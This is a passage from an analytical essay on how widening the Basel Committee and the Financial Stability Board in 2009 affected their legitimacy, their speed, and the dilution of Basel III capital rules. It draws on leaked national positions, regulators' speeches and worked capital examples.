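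*G-group legitimacy in global governance* (Blom 2022) gives the best defence of the current division between members and non-members. It compares the G7 and the G20 over time on economic and financial indicators and on their members' positions in the technical bodies. It concludes that the G20 countries dominate on these measures and that no excluded country has a strong claim to replace a current member. But the study tests whether the membership can be justified, not whether people in excluded countries accept it. Its economic and financial measures also favour large economies. The 2013 report that carried Helleiner's essay points out that developing countries, whatever their weight in global finance, suffer disproportionately when regulation fails. If seats went to the countries with the most to lose from such failures, the membership would be different.

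Paul Martin, Canada's finance minister, proposed a stricter test in 1999. He said governments could not reasonably be expected to follow rules "'forced' on them by a process in which they did not participate". Canada itself belonged to the G7, which had just created the narrow Forum. The widening met Martin's test for the governments it admitted, but not for well over a hundred others.

Still, in United Nations University's *From Crisis Response to Global Financial Coordination* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Bradlow proposes that the G20 set up something like the consultative groups to make up for its own limited legitimacy.

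### Critics in the United States

Officials may reach agreements in Basel that their national legislatures have not accepted. Helleiner anticipated this problem in 2010, when the crisis had made financial regulation an active political issue in the US Congress and the European Parliament.

On 31 January 2017, days after Donald Trump took office, Patrick McHenry, the vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen. He accused the Fed of negotiating rules among "global bureaucrats in foreign lands" without authority, and told it to stop until the president had appointed officials who would put American interests first. *Is the US Poised to Break from Basel III?* (Schwartz 2017) also quotes his complaints about "secretive structures" and an "opaque decision-making process".

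These complaints would apply equally to a committee of ten rich countries, and Americans had made similar ones about the old Basel Committee. Barr and Miller quote John LaFalce, formerly the senior Democrat on McHenry's committee, who in 2005 called the Basel process "fundamentally flawed" and "dangerous". In the same month William Isaac, a former head of the US deposit insurer, compared it to a runaway train. Admitting Brazil and China did not cause this hostility and could not have ended it, because the critics wanted Congress to have more control.

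Yellen defended American participation at a House hearing two weeks later, and the United States stayed in. *Yellen defends Basel co-operation before Congress* describes the exchanges at the hearing as ill-tempered. Randal Quarles, whom Trump appointed to the Federal Reserve later that year, went on to chair the FSB. Michelle Bowman, another Trump appointee, now leads its committee on regulatory cooperation. The administration was suspicious of these bodies but evidently found them more useful with its own people in charge.

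The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Barr and Miller based their defence of the Committee on its comment periods and on the second round of comments that national regulators hold before turning an agreed text into domestic rules. Critics had already argued that this second round was a formality, because regulators were unlikely to rewrite what they had just agreed abroad.

In 2023, when Michael Barr was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, the Fed and two other agencies proposed the American version of the last part of Basel III, known as the endgame. Farm groups, utilities and the civil rights organisation NAACP were among those that objected. Hugh Carney, an executive at the American Bankers Association (not Mark Carney, the former FSB chair), argues in *What happens in Basel doesn't stay there* (2025) that such groups heard about the rules only after the important decisions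 had been made. He wants American regulators to ask for public comment before they negotiate, and Congress to oversee them more closely.

The association could still be right about the timing, even though it lobbies for banks, which generally want lower capital requirements and so gain from any extra chance to reopen a rule. Widening may have made this problem worse, since it must be harder for one country to reopen a text that 28 jurisdictions have settled than one that 13 have.

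Other critics think the banks already have too much access. The FSB's original charter listed the private sector among those the FSB should consult and allowed the chair to invite private-sector representatives to parts of the Plenary. It did not mention other groups in society. The 2012 revision added a requirement for public consultation on proposals. Helleiner wanted the FSB to open its meetings to civil society organisations as well.

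### Russia after February 2022

Russia joined both bodies in 2009, and many of the other members sanctioned it after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 10 March the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts both bodies, announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services, meetings and activities. Ukraine's central bank had appealed for the suspension. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions as they applied (Euronews, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). The Basel Committee still lists the Russian central bank as a member.

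The BIS decision covered only the central bank, but Russia's finance ministry also belongs to the FSB. The Financial Stability Board's *Members of the FSB Regional Consultative Group* for the former Soviet states says that the Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present". The FSB doesn't explain why they agreed, but the other members probably needed Russia to agree, because it could have blocked its own removal under the consensus rule.

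Russia's absence made it easier for the other members to agree. In June 2022 the FSB Plenary issued a statement referring to "Russia's continuing war against Ukraine". A month later the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, with Russia taking part, failed to agree on a joint communiqué.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, acted more openly when it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. It barred Russia from meetings and documents, but Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* reports that Russia must still apply the standards and pay its dues. The suspension was still in force in October 2025, according to Interfax (2025).

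A consensus body can therefore keep working with an adversary among its members, at least if the adversary stays away. Russia agreed to stay away, and the host institution was already applying sanctions. Russia was also a fairly small part of the world's banking system. But China is home to the world's largest banks, so a body that set bank rules without it would leave out much of what it was supposed to regulate.

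The arrangement has disadvantaged countries with no part in the dispute. Russia is the only FSB member in the consultative group for the former Soviet states, which also includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan. Russia's finance ministry hosted the group's first meeting in Moscow. The group has since met in Dilijan, Armenia, and a Russian deputy finance minister is still listed as co-chair. While Russia stays away, the other five countries have no FSB member in their group.

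Russia is also the closest we have to a test of how an entrant behaves once membership no longer benefits it. Andrei Kostin, the head of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, told a meeting of Russian bankers that following many of the Basel principles was becoming absurd. He said they would lead his bank to buy US government bonds that it could not use. "Why do we need Basel?" he asked, in remarks reported in Law360's *Isolated Russian Banks Reconsidering Basel Rulebook*. Kostin does not speak for the regulator. Russia has not resigned from either body, perhaps because keeping an empty seat requires little of it.

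## Whether more members made rule-making slower

Because both bodies need every member's agreement, a member that attends and objects can delay decisions much longer than Russia's empty seat does. Hans Tietmeyer had argued for a small Forum partly because it would get results sooner, and it was reasonable to expect both bodies to slow down when they roughly doubled in size in 2009.

The answer depends on whether one measures the time to a first agreement, to a complete standard, or to adoption in national law. The Basel Committee agreed on the first part of Basel III within a year of proposing it, but took seven more years to agree on most of the rest. As of December 2026, the United States has still not adopted that second part. The longest disputes, though, were between members that had joined long before the widening.

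### Why delay seemed likely

Suppose each member of a committee independently has a small chance, q, of blocking a proposal. With n members, the proposal passes with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 2%, a committee of 13 passes 77% of proposals and a committee of 27 passes 58%. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often members block proposals in Basel.

A committee usually redrafts a blocked proposal. If it kept redrafting until one passed and every draft faced the same odds, 13 members would need 1.3 drafts on average and 27 members would need 1.7, so the larger committee would take about a third longer. The gap widens quickly as members become more likely to block a draft. At a q of 10%, 13 members would need about four drafts on average and 27 would need about 17.

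Meetings also take longer when more people speak. The FSB's Plenary has 73 representatives, including those from international bodies. If each spoke for five minutes on one item, the round would last just over six hours.

Writing for Risk.net as the new members arrived, Jeffery pointed out in *Role models required* that Basel II had already taken nearly a decade to introduce, and thought that adding more countries was "unlikely to help matters". His example of a tense negotiation, however, involved two founding members of a small committee. In 2001, Germany nearly derailed the talks in a quarrel with the United States over capital for loans to small and medium-sized companies.

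### Basel II and Basel III

The Committee published its first proposal for Basel II in June 1999 and the agreed text, largely as a single document, in June 2004. It published its first proposals for Basel III in December 2009 and the agreed text in December 2010. The larger committee took one year to get from first proposals to a first agreement, compared with five years for the smaller one.

This comparison makes Basel III look faster than it was. The Committee had begun work on some of its main elements before the crisis, so the negotiators of 2010 had a head start. They also left a large part of the job for later. The 2010 text tightened what banks could count as capital and raised the ratios, but it left much of the calculation of risk-weighted assets unchanged. Large banks could still use their own models to decide how risky their assets were. If the Committee's standard weights gave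 a bank 100 of risk-weighted assets and the bank's model gave 60, the bank needed only 4.8 of capital instead of 8 to meet an 8% requirement.

The Committee dealt with this in December 2017 by limiting the use of models. One of the limits was an output floor, which stops a bank's modelled total from falling below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. With the floor, the bank in the example would need 5.8 in capital.

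The rules on market risk, the risk that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank trades will lose value, took longer still. The Committee agreed on them in January 2016. According to the memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the governors and heads of supervision sent them back for review in December 2017 because of technical problems, and the Committee published the final version in January 2019.

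| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Committee | 13 by the end | 27, then 28 |
| First proposal | June 1999 | December 2009 |
| First agreed text | June 2004 | December 2010 |
| Complete text | June 2004 | December 2017; market risk January 2019 |
| Time to first agreement | 5 years | 1 year |
| Time to complete agreement | 5 years | 8 to 9 years |

The Committee had almost the same members in 2010 as in 2017, so their number cannot explain why the first part took one year and the second took seven. Neither of the last two rows shows by itself whether widening slowed the Committee. Urgency and difficulty probably explain the difference. In 2010 the crisis was fresh and the G20 leaders wanted new rules quickly. By 2016 the urgency had faded, and the questions still open were the ones on which the members disagreed most.

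The crisis that brought in the new members also made governments impatient for new rules, so we cannot tell from the quick start whether widening itself slowed the work. A committee of 13 might have finished the first text in eight months, or the second in four years. A fairer test would compare the committee with a similar body that faced the crisis without taking in new members, but such a body is hard to find. Walter notes that the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the equivalent body for securities markets, also invited regulators from Brazil, China and India onto its main technical committee in February 2009.

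Walter also counted what the two bodies published each year, from 1988 for the Basel Committee and from 1999 for the Forum and the FSB. Both counts rose after 2008 and stayed higher. The Basel Committee's peaked in 2014 and was still well above its pre-crisis level in 2018, when his figures end. The FSB published far more each year than the Forum had. Individual standards also grew longer. The Committee's first standard on market risk, from 1996, has 56 pages, and the 2019 version has 136.

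Walter calls this count a crude indicator of productivity, and it is an even cruder measure of speed. He included revised and superseded standards, so a rule that the Committee had to write twice, like the one on market risk, is counted twice. The totals reflect how much work the members took on more than how long each rule took. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion among 27 members had brought the Committee's work to a halt.

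### Why the veto calculation misleads

The calculation above assumes that all members are equally likely to object. Suppose instead that three members each block 10% of proposals and the others never block any. A committee of 13 then passes 73% of proposals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If 14 members who never block proposals join, it still passes 73%.

The Basel Committee seems more like the second committee than the first. Its longest disputes have been between the United States and European members, over small-company loans in Basel II, the new capital and liquidity standards in 2009 and 2010, and the output floor in the winter of 2016–17. In the last of these, the EU signalled that it would not apply the result.

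Objections also tend to come in groups. A rule that makes mortgages expensive will upset every country whose banks hold a lot of them, so ten countries may object together or none may. A newcomer that objects only when an existing member already does will not make a block more likely. The dispute over trade finance partly fit this pattern, since the Committee's European members shared the emerging-market members' worry.

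Members can also change a proposal instead of blocking it. In American Banker's *The death of the Basel Committee has been greatly exaggerated*, Greg Lyons, a lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, explained that the 2017 deal was possible because the argument was about a number, and the Americans were willing to accept a lower one. "In some sense, you can always reach a consensus by dropping the standard," he said. He suspected that the Committee had expected to publish something much stronger a year earlier. A committee that grows may therefore keep to its timetable but produce weaker rules, which a list of dates would not show.

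The dates also leave out proposals that the Committee abandons. When several members opposed ending the zero risk weight on government bonds, the Committee kept the old rule, so there is no date of agreement to count. Anyone who times only the finished rules will underestimate how much vetoes obstruct rule-making.

Another possible reason the Committee did not slow down more is that the newcomers had limited influence. Duvvuri Subbarao complained that the advanced economies brought deals to the formal meeting almost settled. If he was right, a small group still did much of the negotiating, and this helped the Committee keep some of its earlier speed. That speed would then be a poor argument for widening, because a body that gave its new members a real part in the drafting might work more slowly.

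### From Basel to national law

Members have taken longest to adopt national rules for the market risk standard. They agreed to apply it by 1 January 2022, then postponed the date to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had applied it by mid-2024. As of early December 2026, the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom still have not.

| | Most of the 2017 rules | Market-risk rules |
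|---|---|---|
| United States | Final rule expected in December 2026; the proposal set no start date | Part of the same proposal, with departures from the Basel text |
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | January 2027, softened for three years |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | January 2027; banks' own models from January 2028 |

The American delay comes from regulators starting over several times. The Federal Reserve estimated that the 2023 proposal would raise capital requirements by 16% for the bank holding companies it covered, and that a 2024 revision would raise them by 9% for the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026) and opened a new 90-day consultation.

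The new version had no start date. Without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get money and staff for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). In June, American banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). If the industry gets the date it wants, American banks will start to follow the 2017 agreement more than ten years after the Committee reached it.

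The EU and Britain have each delayed rules partly because of the Americans. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains Britain's final rules, explains that in January 2025 the authority delayed them by a year because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would act and was concerned about competitiveness and growth. The European Commission postponed the market-risk rules twice, using up the two years of delay that EU law allows.

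In June 2026 the European Commission then adopted temporary adjustments to the new market-risk rules, including an optional multiplier that offsets any increase the rules cause in a bank's capital requirement until the end of 2029. The Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

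Governments watch one another closely because a country that tightens its rules alone may lose banking business to other countries. Each would therefore prefer the others to go first. Common minimum standards solve this problem only if everyone applies them at about the same time.

Once one large member falls behind, the others have a reason to wait and then to rewrite the rules. Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (the market-risk rules), that the Commission would begin work on new rules later in the year to keep the EU level with the United States. According to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026), the US rejection of the output floor has left the EU with further decisions to make.

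All of this could have happened in a smaller committee. American, British and other European supervisors were already members before 2009, and Walter points out that the United States had conspicuously failed to adopt Basel II when the Committee had 13 members. He also counted how many of 19 Basel standards each member had failed to start adopting on schedule as of May 2019. The emerging members were behind the richer ones overall, with Mexico and China the slowest, but the emerging members' average was about the same as the American figure and better than Australia's.

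A country's financial system may matter more than the number of countries on the Committee. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, compared how quickly the Committee's members put the parts of Basel III into effect between 2011 and 2019. In bank-based countries, companies borrow mostly from banks, while in others they raise more of their money by selling shares and bonds. Mitchell argues that governments in bank-based countries have to look after their banks whether or not the banks lobby, because the economy would suffer if they cut back their lending. He found that these countries were faster to implement rules that suited their banks and slower to implement rules that did not.

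Most emerging economies depend heavily on banks, so the widening probably added members that would be slow to adopt unwelcome rules. But so do several older members, including Germany and Italy. The finding does not explain the American delay, since American companies raise much of their money in markets, and Mitchell's data stop before the final Basel III rules were due. A change of administration and a determined industry campaign can evidently delay a country's rules whatever its financial system.

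### The FSB and artificial intelligence

The FSB's work on AI in finance shows how fast a widened body moves without a crisis. It published its first report on the subject, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*, in November 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2024 it published a report on what AI might mean for financial stability. In June 2026, more than eight years after the first report, it opened a consultation on 12 practices it thinks financial firms should follow.

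The FSB's 12 practices are not binding. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, which Freas, Werry and Simon wrote for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes them as a summary of what leading firms already do and not a new international standard. The practices include ranking uses of AI by risk, defining when a person must review an important decision, and planning how to leave an outside supplier. In one case study, a large international bank's AI system monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new fraud rules for staff to approve. The system now drives 75% of the bank's rules on card fraud, so the bank was using a form of human review every day before the FSB had settled its advice.

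Advice like this should be easier to agree on than a capital requirement. No member has to change its law, so none has much reason to block it, and firms can use it without waiting for their governments. The FSB still needed more than eight years to move from a first report to a draft. Its membership hardly changed in that time, so the dates cannot show whether a smaller body would have been quicker. Nothing forced it to move faster, since no AI failure had shaken the financial system as mortgage losses did in 2008, and no G20 summit had set a deadline like the one of March 2009. The consultation closed over the summer, leaving the FSB to consider the comments before settling a final text.

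## Whether the rules became weaker, and who weakened them

A committee can keep to its timetable by agreeing to weaker rules, so we cannot judge the Basel agreements by their dates alone. A rule's quality depends on how strict it is and how little it was diluted, and a rule can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

Basel III required far more of banks than Basel II had, but less than the Committee first proposed. The best evidence on who weakened it covers regulators from five rich countries and the EU, who had taken part in the Committee's work long before 2009. These regulators tended to oppose proposals that would have hurt their own largest banks more than foreign ones. Comparable evidence on the 2009 entrants is missing.

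### One bank under Basel II and Basel III

The 8% capital requirement of 1988, which Basel II kept, was weaker than it looked because only 2 of the 8 percentage points had to be common equity, meaning the money shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. A bank could make up the rest with other instruments, some close to long-term debt. Common equity protects depositors best because it absorbs losses while the bank is still running. Holders of the debt-like instruments often lost nothing unless the bank failed.

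Basel III raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It also added a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank may run down in bad times if it limits its dividends and bonuses. In normal times a bank therefore needs 7%.

A bank with assets of 1,000 might have risk-weighted assets of 500 under the Committee's standard weights but only 300 under its own models. Basel II required it to hold 6 of common equity (2% of 300), so a 0.6% fall in the value of its assets could wipe out its shareholders. The 2010 text requires 21 (7% of 300). The 2017 output floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 362.5 (72.5% of 500), which raises the requirement to 25.4.

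| | Basel II, 2004 | Basel III, 2010 | Basel III with the 2017 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 300 | 300 | 362.5 |
| Common equity needed | 6 | 21 | 25.4 |
| Fall in asset values that would use it up | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Tier 1 capital needed under the leverage ratio | no rule | 30 | 30 |

The last row shows the leverage ratio, which Basel III introduced in case the risk weights are wrong. It does not use the weights and requires a bank to have Tier 1 capital (common equity plus a few similar instruments) worth 3% of its total assets. For this bank it is the most demanding of the rules.

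Basel III also set the first global minimums for liquidity. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The net stable funding ratio requires it to fund its long-term lending with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn within a year.

These increases are large, but they start from a very low base. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, points out that the new 4.5% minimum was less than half of what the largest banks had maintained before the crisis, and quotes Bank of England economists who thought the right ratio was at least twice the one agreed in Basel.

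Basel II had instead loosened the rules. One of the Committee's initial stated aims was to at least maintain the overall level of capital, but an American impact study that Lall cites found that minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5% on average for banks using their own models.

The Committee was also lenient on securitisations, bonds that pay out from pools of loans such as mortgages. Its first draft in 1999 gave the top-rated ones a risk weight of 20%. After the industry lobbied, the Committee set the final weight at 7% for banks with their own models. A bank holding 100 worth of these bonds then needed 0.56 of capital instead of 1.60, and securitised assets later made some of the largest losses of the crisis. All of this happened before any of the 2009 entrants joined, when the Committee's members were rich countries.

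### What the leaked positions show

The Basel Committee does not publish its minutes or reveal which members opposed a proposal. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, therefore used reports in the trade publication Risk.net, which described national positions unusually openly. They think that members of the working groups, or the Committee's own staff, leaked the information. They filled gaps with German parliamentary documents, testimony by American officials, British minutes and newspaper articles. They call these data voting records, but the Committee never votes, so the data are positions that journalists and officials reported.

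The study covers 30 issues on which the Committee published proposals, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. It records the positions of regulators from Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States on all 30 issues, and the EU's position on the Basel III issues. This gives 172 pairs of a regulator and an issue (8 × 5 plus 22 × 6).

The study then compared each regulator's position with that of its national champion, a large firm whose home government tends to defend its interests abroad. It used the largest banks by assets as the champions and took their positions from their letters to the Committee's public consultations. A bank scored −2 if it wanted the Committee to abandon the proposal, −1 if it objected to parts of it, and 0 if it was indifferent or did not write. The scale ran up to +2 for strong support, but the study found no large bank that supported a new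 rule.

For regulators the researchers recorded only whether they opposed a proposal. If they found no information, they counted the regulator as not opposed.

| Position of the national champion | Cases | Regulator opposed the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Did not oppose | 53 | 0 |
| Opposed | 119 | 36 (30%) |
| Opposed, and the proposal affected champions unequally | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Opposed, and the proposal did not affect champions unequally | 83 | 8 (10%) |

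The last two rows split up the 119 cases in the second row. A proposal counted as affecting champions unequally if one country's champion strongly opposed it while another country's was indifferent. Eight of the 30 issues met this test.

Regulators ignored their champion bank's objections in 83 of the 119 cases, or about 70%. This share should have been much lower if large banks simply told their regulators what to do. Regulators sided with their bank mainly when it risked falling behind foreign rivals.

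The pattern holds after statistically accounting for some countries objecting more than others and some issues being more contentious than others. A one-point move down the scale by the champion was associated with a 30 percentage point increase in the chance that its regulator objected. The increase was 45 points on the eight unequal issues and about 8 points on the others, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The positions of smaller banks made no clear difference after accounting for the champion's position.

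The study counts a regulator as not opposed when it finds no report of an objection, which could exaggerate these results. Journalists are more likely to report a regulator's objection when a large bank is complaining loudly about the same proposal. If a regulator objected quietly to something its banks did not mind, Risk.net may never have heard of it, so the zero in the first row of the table may be too low.

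Haselmann and colleagues also examined about 1,500 speeches that officials gave between 2009 and 2016. They used software to find sentences about regulation and compared the numbers of positive and negative words in them. After the Committee published a proposal that the national champion opposed, the regulator's remarks about regulation were about 6 percentage points less likely to be favourable, and about 9 points less likely on the unequal issues. The tone of remarks on other subjects, such as growth and inflation, did not change. The measure is rough, but it suggests that some regulators changed their position after hearing from their banks.

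Andreas Dombret of the German central bank is the clearest example. In October 2015 he called an output floor "a reasonable approach", but in November 2016 he listed "not introducing an output floor" among Germany's aims for the coming negotiations.

*Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a set of conference slides by Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), contains a similar pair of quotations from Andrew Bailey, who now chairs the FSB. Before a consultation he called the rise in capital standards a necessary correction. Afterwards he rejected the view that banks still needed much more capital. This example is weaker, since someone can consistently support one increase and oppose the next. The 2022 paper attributes the later remark to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve, so the hand-collected material may contain other errors.

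The paper has circulated since at least 2021 but does not seem to have appeared in a journal. In May 2026 the web page of Sarkar, a co-author, still listed no journal for it.

### How much the Committee watered down

To measure dilution, Haselmann and colleagues compared each published proposal with the final rule. They classed 11 of the 30 as watered down. The Committee dropped seven of these, substantially relaxed two, and finished two very late without weakening them. The 11 include all eight issues that affected champions unequally and only three of the other 22.

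The leverage ratio is one of the two rules that the Committee relaxed. According to the paper, the proposal was 5% and the final figure was 3%. The bank with assets of 1,000 would have needed 50 of Tier 1 capital under the proposal and needs 30 under the final rule. Basel II's risk-weighted minimum for Tier 1 was 4%, or 12 for this bank. The final rule therefore still raised the bank's requirement, but by only about half as much as proposed.

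The study also allows a rough comparison of the Committee before and after it widened. Three of the eight Basel II proposals lost strength in this way, as did eight of the 22 Basel III proposals, which is just over a third in both cases. This is weak evidence, because one different judgement about Basel II would move its share by more than 12 percentage points. But it does not support the idea that a committee of 27 or 28 members waters down proposals far more than a committee of 13.

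The paper wrongly counts two proposals as dropped, the output floor and the new standard formula for operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and lawsuits). The Committee adopted weaker versions of both in December 2017, so they may still belong among the 11.

Lall also counts the minimum capital ratio, the two liquidity rules and the extra capital for the largest banks as diluted. Haselmann and colleagues include none of these in their list of 11, and they describe the liquidity rules as almost unchanged. Lall argues that the Committee weakened the liquidity rules by relaxing their assumptions. For example, if a rule assumes that households will withdraw 10% of their deposits in a bad month, a bank with 600 of deposits needs 60 of liquid assets to cover the withdrawals. If the Committee cuts the assumption to 5%, the bank needs only 30, although the rule keeps the same name and the same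 30-day test.

Counting these four would bring the overall total to 15 of 30 and the Basel III total to 12 of 22 proposals. This would not show that the larger committee was worse, because Lall is at least as harsh about Basel II.

The study's larger gap is that it has no data on China, India, Brazil or any other country that joined in 2009. Its list of 30 issues also has no separate entry for trade finance or government bonds, the two disputes in which Andrew Walter found emerging members playing a visible part. The study therefore shows that incumbents weakened the rules, but cannot show whether the newcomers did too.

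### How a national champion weakens a rule

The dispute over the output floor shows how a bank's complaint can change a global rule. American law already stopped large banks from using their models to set risk weights far below the standard ones, so a Basel floor would cost them little. European banks relied more heavily on models. A floor of 75% would raise the example bank's risk-weighted assets from 300 to 375 and the common equity it needs from 21 to 26.3. If a rival in New York needs no extra equity, it can offer cheaper loans.

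Regulators learn about these differences from the consultation, because banks from every country write in. The study recorded strong opposition to the floor from the British, French, German, Japanese and EU champions and indifference from the American one. A regulator whose bank faces a disadvantage then has a reason to object, and under the consensus rule the others cannot outvote it. They can drop the proposal, delay it or offer a softer version.

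In July 2017 the governor of the Bank of France, François Villeroy de Galhau, warned that a 75% floor would affect half of international banks. In December the members settled on 72.5%. The lower floor reduced the common equity required of the bank in the example by 0.9, a small concession for getting a floor at all.

American and British banks with large trading businesses also fought the new market-risk rules, and Haselmann and colleagues attribute the weakening of rules like these mainly to American and British opposition. They conclude that proposals are most likely to survive when they affect the large banks of the powerful members in similar ways. A country with little influence may have to adopt rules that suit foreign banks.

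Admitting new members could in principle lead to more disputes, because each has its own large banks that a proposal might hurt. The effect depends largely on what those banks do. If a Chinese or Brazilian bank mostly lends to companies and households, as many European banks do, its regulator will often object to the same proposals as Germany's, which adds no new disputes. A bank with an unusual business, or one that its government lends through, could create new ones.

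### Other explanations for the same pattern

Haselmann and colleagues lean towards regulatory capture as the explanation, in which officials come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. They tested this by looking at officials' careers. On the unequal issues, the speeches of officials who had worked in large banks for more than five years followed the champion's position more closely, but only by about two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate capture from other motives.

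Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on “The Political Economy of Financial Regulation”*, suggests that regulators and banks may object to the same proposals simply because they have the same information. Nobody knows exactly what a new rule will do, and the Committee consults to find out. If a German bank and the German central bank both calculate that a proposal will cut lending in Germany, they may object independently. Testing this would require evidence on whether regulators respond differently to the same facts when a large bank provides them.

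Koetter (2021), in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, questions the use of the published draft as the starting point, because it is already the result of talks among regulators, and perhaps with their banks. If a champion persuaded its regulator early, the proposal may have been weak from the start, and the study would record no dilution. He also asks whether the same bank could count as the champion of both France and the EU. This matters because the two champions' positions sometimes differ. On the trading-book rules, for example, the study lists the French champion as strongly opposed and the EU's as indifferent.

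Studies of national banking systems offer another explanation for European resistance to higher capital requirements, one that does not depend on regulatory capture. The political scientists Howarth and Quaglia trace countries' different positions on Basel III to how their banks raised capital and how closely banks and companies depended on one another. A savings bank owned by a local government cannot easily sell shares to the public, so it has more trouble meeting a rule that accepts only common equity. If local companies have few other sources of money, the government will worry about them as well as the bank. This explanation also fits Mitchell's finding that countries dependent on bank lending were slower to implement the parts of Basel III that did not suit their banks.

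If regulators were protecting lending in general, though, smaller banks' objections should have influenced them too. Haselmann and colleagues found that these objections did not, although their evidence is limited because large and small banks often agreed. Regulators also followed the champion just as closely in countries where small banks had a large share of the market as they did elsewhere.

In a doctoral thesis on bank capital rules after the crisis, Commain (2022) sets three conditions for showing that lobbying had influence. The rule must have changed, the change must match what the lobby wanted, and the lobbying must have caused the change. Haselmann and colleagues have good evidence on the first two. The speeches provide some evidence on the third, but nobody outside the negotiations can see why a regulator conceded.

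Dilution may also improve a rule. Hoshi gives the example of the output floor. Banks can abuse their own models, but under standard weights, if loans to two companies carry the same weight, a bank has an incentive to lend to the riskier one, which pays more interest for the same capital. A compromise may work better than the first draft. Hoshi adds that the consensus rule may protect banks with different business models from a standard that would make them all alike, and may make members more willing to apply what they agreed. *The political economy of the G20 agenda on financial regulation*, an OECD working paper, offers some support for the last point, reporting that countries with large banking sectors and globally important banks have better records of applying the agreed rules. Those are the countries whose champions had the most influence over the texts.

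This defence works better for some proposals than for others. The crisis showed within a few years that cutting the risk weight on top-rated securitisations from 20% to 7% was a mistake. Anyone who calls a concession a correction should be able to say what was wrong with the original.

### Large banks arrived first

Haselmann and colleagues study what happened after the Committee published a draft, while Lall concentrates on who helped to shape it. He argues that the people who learn about a planned rule first have the most influence over it, because rules become harder to change as officials spend years on the technical work and banks invest in new systems. Legislatures could correct the result, but they rarely try because capital rules are so technical.

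His main example is the use of banks' own models in Basel II. The Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby for the world's largest banks, began pressing for it in November 1997. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, had helped to found the institute, and its managing director was a friend of William McDonough, the Committee's chairman during most of the work on Basel II. The 1999 draft of Basel II covered the idea in a few paragraphs. By the middle of 2000, the Committee's working group was developing it with the institute's help, and the 2001 draft described it in detail.

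Smaller banks mostly found out about the approach from that second draft. An official at an American community bank association told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". The People's Bank of China complained that the draft mainly served "large and complex banks in G-10 countries". In 2002 five large developing countries protested at a meeting in Cape Town, and McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The draft changed little before the final text of 2004.

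Lall gives a similar account of Basel III. In June 2010 the institute estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and cost more than nine million jobs. In August the Basel Committee and the FSB published their own estimate of the loss in output, 0.38%, about an eighth as much. A month later the members nevertheless settled on the 4.5% minimum. Lall regards this as a victory for the banks, because they largely got the outcome they wanted even though their estimate had failed.

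The sequence of events suggests, but does not prove, that early lobbying caused the result. Many officials in the late 1990s thought that the old risk weights were crude and that good models would do better, so they might have adopted the models anyway. The institute also lost important arguments. It opposed a binding minimum leverage ratio and attacked the liquidity rules, but Basel III included softer versions of both.

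Lall's claim that early decisions are nearly impossible to reverse looks weaker now than it did in 2012. In 2017 the Committee limited the use of models, which the institute had defended for years. But that reversal came 13 years after the Basel II agreement and required the worst financial crisis in decades, so he was right that early decisions are hard to reverse.

In 2001, developing countries outside the Committee could write letters, as China and India did, but the important choice had already been made without them. From 2009, a seat gave them earlier notice, but not the friendships and technical staff that let the largest banks get involved before the drafting began.

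### Why Basel III was stricter than Basel II

The obvious explanation for the stricter rules is the crisis. Basel II lowered capital requirements for the largest banks after the Asian crisis of 1997, which did most of its damage outside the Committee's member countries. Basel III raised them after a crisis in the members' own banks. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20 leaders ordered new rules by the end of 2010, including higher capital, a leverage ratio and liquidity standards, and the Committee proposed all of these that December. Several proposals became milder during 2010, as the economy began to recover and the detailed work moved back to the technical groups. Membership did not change that year, so it cannot account for the softening.

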